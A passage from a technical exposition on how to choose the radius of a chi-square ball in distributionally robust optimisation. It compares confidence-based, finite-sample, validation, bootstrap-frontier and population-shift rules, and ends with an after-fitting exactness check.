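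Owen's version instead measures distance by the product of the relative weights, and Duchi and colleagues prove the same limit for smooth divergences in general. The interval doesn't require a separate estimate of the variance, and it never extends below zero if the losses are non-negative.

One degree of freedom is enough because the learner is estimating only one number. A ball meant to contain the whole distribution has to be much larger. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compared the two calibrations on a newsvendor problem, where a seller orders stock before knowing demand. When demand could take 20 values, a ball designed to contain the true distribution with 95% probability used 19 degrees of freedom, which made its penalty about 5.5 standard errors. With 30 observations, this ball covered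 the expected loss in all 1,000 simulations. With one degree of freedom, coverage stayed between 94% and 96% for every number of demand values tested.

The approximation can be poor in small samples or with heavy tails. Duchi and colleagues simulated nominal 95% confidence intervals for the lowest achievable expected loss. The table gives the actual coverage of the robust interval and then of an ordinary normal interval.

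| Problem | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio of 20 assets | 91.0% / 93.8% | 95.3% / 95.2% | 96.4% / 95.5% |
| Newsvendor with several products | 77.7% / 85.6% | 92.8% / 94.3% | 94.7% / 94.9% |
| CVaR with heavy tails | 46.3% / 100% | 53.1% / 98.5% | 66.9% / 94.7% |

In the heavy-tailed problem, the robust interval's coverage did not reach 94% until n = 100,000. (The paper describes the divergence in these simulations as ½(t − 1)². Together with ρ = 3.84, that would imply about 99% coverage in large samples, so the code probably used (t − 1)².)

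### Covering every candidate model

A learner picks the model after seeing the losses, so a bound for one fixed model may not hold for the chosen one. In a smooth problem with few parameters and a single best model, this matters little in large samples, because the chosen model's excess risk is of order 1/n, which is small compared with a margin of order 1/√n.

The choice of radius matters more when many models nearly tie, or when a bound on expected loss must hold for every possible decision. In Lam's newsvendor problem with continuous demand, intervals based on the one-model radius covered the expected losses of all 20 order quantities at once in only 82% to 85% of simulations. One-sided bounds did so in 84% to 90%.

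Lam's correction replaces the chi-square quantile with a quantile of the largest squared error, in standard errors, over all decisions. This raised two-sided coverage to between 93% and 96%. Lam approximates the quantile with a formula from random geometry, but for a finite list of models one can simulate it:

1. Draw n independent standard normal numbers g₁, …, gₙ.
2. For each model, compute G = Σ gᵢ(ℓᵢ − m)/(s√n).
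3. Record the largest G² over the models, or the largest G for a one-sided bound.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile. For a one-sided bound, this percentile is √(nη) itself. For a two-sided bound it is nη.

Using the same normal random numbers for every model preserves the correlations between their losses. If the models' errors were independent, a one-sided bound would need about 2.8 standard errors for 20 models and 3.9 for 1,000. It needs fewer when the models have similar losses. The theory requires a model class simple enough for a central limit theorem to hold across all its members at once, which is hard to justify for a large neural network.

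### Radii from finite-sample theory

Finite-sample proofs give much larger radii because they have to cover unfavourable distributions and rich model classes. For d parameters, Duchi and Namkoong suggest

ρ = log(2/δ) + d · log(2nDL),

where δ is the allowed failure probability, D is the diameter of the parameter set and L limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. With d = 10, n = 10,000, DL = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives ρ ≈ 103. Since η = 2ρ/n, the penalty is about 14 standard errors. Their theorem requires a ρ nine times as large as this formula supplies, which raises the penalty to 43.

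The guarantee also adds a correction of (11/6)Mη to the robust objective, where M is the range of the losses. In the 50-dimensional simulation with n = 100 and η = 13, that correction exceeds 2,000 if the parameter set includes the origin, while the robust solution's average excess risk was only 0.71. The resulting bound would hold in nearly all samples rather than 95%, but it would be useless for setting a budget. The formula is a better guide to how the radius should grow with the number of parameters than to what the radius should be.

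### Validation on the mean loss

Someone who wants the lowest expected loss on the population the sample came from can try several radii, including zero, and keep the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data. Cross-validation repeats this, holding out a different part of the sample each time. It requires no assumptions about the noise, and it can select a radius of zero, which means using no robustness at all.

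Validation often has to detect tiny differences in risk. In the earlier example of estimating a mean with exponential noise, a penalty of two standard errors at n = 1,000 raises the average excess risk from 0.001 to 0.003. On a validation set of another 1,000 examples, the measured difference in risk between the penalised and unpenalised estimates has a standard error of about 0.0028, even though both are tested on the same examples. Validation will therefore often favour the worse estimate.

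The choice also depends on the validation measure. On the protease data, selecting by held-out logistic loss would have led to ERM, while selecting by held-out error rate would have led to the largest radius in the table.

Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the data, so the chosen radius η may need adjusting for the final fit on all of it. If the radius is meant to cover sampling error, η should fall by a fifth to keep the number of standard errors the same. If it is meant to cover a change in the population, η should stay as it is.

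### The bootstrap mean–variance frontier

Gotoh and colleagues argue that tuning on the mean alone ignores the reduction in the variance of future losses. They propose estimating both the mean and the variance with the bootstrap, which treats the original sample as the population.

1. Draw n examples from the sample with replacement.
2. Solve the robust problem on this new sample for each value of δ on a grid.
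3. Compute the mean and variance of each solution's reward on the original sample.
4. Repeat, then average the means and the variances. Add the variance of the means across repetitions, so that the total includes the instability of the solution itself.

Plotting the mean against the variance for each δ gives a frontier. The user picks a point on it beyond which reducing the variance further would worsen the mean too much.

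Their first example is logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer cases, with ten measurements per case and a soft KL penalty. At δ = 0.2, the estimated mean log-likelihood was 1.1% better than under ordinary maximum likelihood, and its variance was 33% lower. At δ = 0.4, the mean was about the same as under maximum likelihood and the variance was almost 40% lower. The evidence for the gain in the mean is weak because it comes from 25 bootstrap samples and the best point on the curve. The fall in variance is much larger, and a separate test, with half of the cases for training and half for evaluation, produced a frontier of similar shape.

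The second example uses 50 months of returns on ten industry portfolios, with exponential utility as the reward. Every δ above zero lowered the estimated mean utility, so tuning on the mean would have selected δ = 0, which gives no robustness. But δ = 3 reduced the variance by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. Gotoh and colleagues consider values of δ between 2 and 5 reasonable. By contrast, a KL ball calibrated to contain the whole distribution with 95% confidence corresponded to δ = 58, at the very conservative end of the frontier. In three later 50-month periods, raising δ again lowered both the variance and the mean.

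The recommended values may be modest under the conversion formula. If the utility had a standard deviation of 0.05, δ = 3 would correspond to √η ≈ 0.15, or about 1.1 standard errors at n = 50.

The frontier doesn't determine δ, because someone still has to decide how much average reward to give up for a reduction in variance. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh and colleagues extend the frontier to other neighbourhoods by replacing the variance with the corresponding measure of spread. For total variation, for example, the frontier plots the mean cost against the range.

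They also review satisficing, in which the user names an acceptable worst-case cost T and looks for the decision that keeps the cost within T over the largest neighbourhood. For a chi-square ball within the exactness condition, this means choosing the model with the highest (T − m)/s. A manager may find it easier to name a cost limit than a radius or a variance penalty.

### Radii that do not shrink

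A fixed radius can give a first-order improvement over ERM when suitable side information is available, such as symmetric noise in some regressions. To choose the radius, *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* estimates how the excess risk changes with the size of the adjustment, using either formulas or the bootstrap, and picks the size with the largest estimated reduction.

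The best size can be far from any confidence-based radius. For squared loss with uniform noise, it was η = 0.8, about 300 times the one-model radius at n = 1,000. Estimating the best size can also take a lot of data. The squared-loss formula uses the sixth moment, and a sample estimate of that moment from 1,000 normally distributed observations has a standard error of about 21% of the true value.

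Lam and Wang also tested their approach on newsvendor problems in which observed features help predict demand. Their adjusted solution significantly reduced cost in eight of nine combinations of dataset and estimator. This supports their general method of using side information but doesn't test the chi-square radius.

If the side information might be wrong, η = 0 or a radius of order 1/n is safer, because a fixed radius could leave a permanent bias.

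### Radii for a changed population

For protection against a real change, the size of the change determines the radius. If a group's share of the population may move from q to q′, the smallest chi-square ball that allows for it has

η = (q′ − q)²/(q(1 − q)).

If a group's share rises from 5% to 15%, η ≈ 0.21. The ball of this radius also includes many other reweightings of the same size, some of which concentrate on hard examples from every group. If only the group shares can change, reweighting whole groups protects against this shift less pessimistically.

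A validation set drawn from the training distribution can't supply q′. Suppose a minority group makes up 20% of both the training and validation data. Model A has an error rate of 10% on the majority and 30% on the minority, while model B has 15% on both. The validation error is 14% for A and 15% for B, which favours A. If the minority's share rises to 40%, A's error rate becomes 18% and B's stays at 15%. More validation data from the same distribution would only make the choice of A more certain.

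If the data record each example's group, the learner can reweight the validation losses to match the group shares expected in the new population. Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. When the weights have a mean squared deviation of η, an estimate from n validation examples is roughly as precise as one from n/(1 + η) equally weighted examples. At η = 4, which covers a population made up of the minority alone, 1,000 examples give only the precision of 200.

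One can also compare models by their worst-case validation loss over a ball. The training radius can differ between models, but the evaluation radius must be the same for all of them. One can't choose the evaluation radius by minimising this loss, because the loss can only rise with that radius and the procedure would always select a radius of zero.

Reweighting doesn't help if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, or if the new population contains inputs that never appear in the old one. Testing for those changes requires data from the new population or a credible model of how it differs.

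### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Purpose | Rule | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on one model's expected loss | η = 2.71/n for 95% confidence | That the normal approximation is accurate at this sample size |
| Bound for every candidate model | Quantile of the largest standardised error | How the candidates' losses are correlated |
| Proven guarantee at a finite sample size | Radius from a theorem | The range of the losses and the complexity of the class |
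| Lowest expected loss on the same population | Validation on the mean loss, with η = 0 among the options | Which loss matters in use |
| Less variable future losses | Bootstrap frontier | How much average performance to give up |
| First-order improvement over ERM | Non-shrinking radius, tuned on estimated excess risk | Correct and relevant side information |
| Protection against a change in the mix of examples | η computed from the change | How large the change could be |

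### Checking exactness after fitting

Whichever rule supplies the radius, the learner should check afterwards whether the two objectives are equal at the fitted model. This takes one pass through the training data. Compute every example's loss with the final parameters, turning off any random changes to the inputs or the network. Then find the mean, the standard deviation and the smallest loss, and test whether

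√η · (m − ℓ_min)/s ≤ 1.

For the soft penalty, the test is λ ≥ (m − ℓ_min)/2. It gives the same result as the test for the radius η when λ is set to the matching value, s/(2√η).

The learner must check the condition on the whole training set, because the ball reweights training examples and a small batch can miss the smallest loss. If the model above with s = 0.4 has a mean loss of 0.3 and a smallest loss close to zero, the condition holds up to η ≈ 1.8. The model meets it easily at η = 0.0064, but would fail it at η = 4 if retraining at that radius left its losses much the same.

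If the solution globally minimises the robust objective and passes the test, it also minimises the standard-deviation penalty. For a neural network trained on the penalty, passing shows only that the robust and penalised objectives have the same value at that model. Some examples may still have had negative weights earlier in training, so the test is worth repeating at intermediate checkpoints.

If the model fails the test, the learner can sort the losses, compute the true worst case and subtract it from m + √η · s. The gap may not matter if it is small relative to the differences between candidate models. If it is large, the learner should report which objective produced the model and not describe one as the other. The model might pass the test with a smaller radius, but choosing the radius for that reason would give up protection that the original purpose required.
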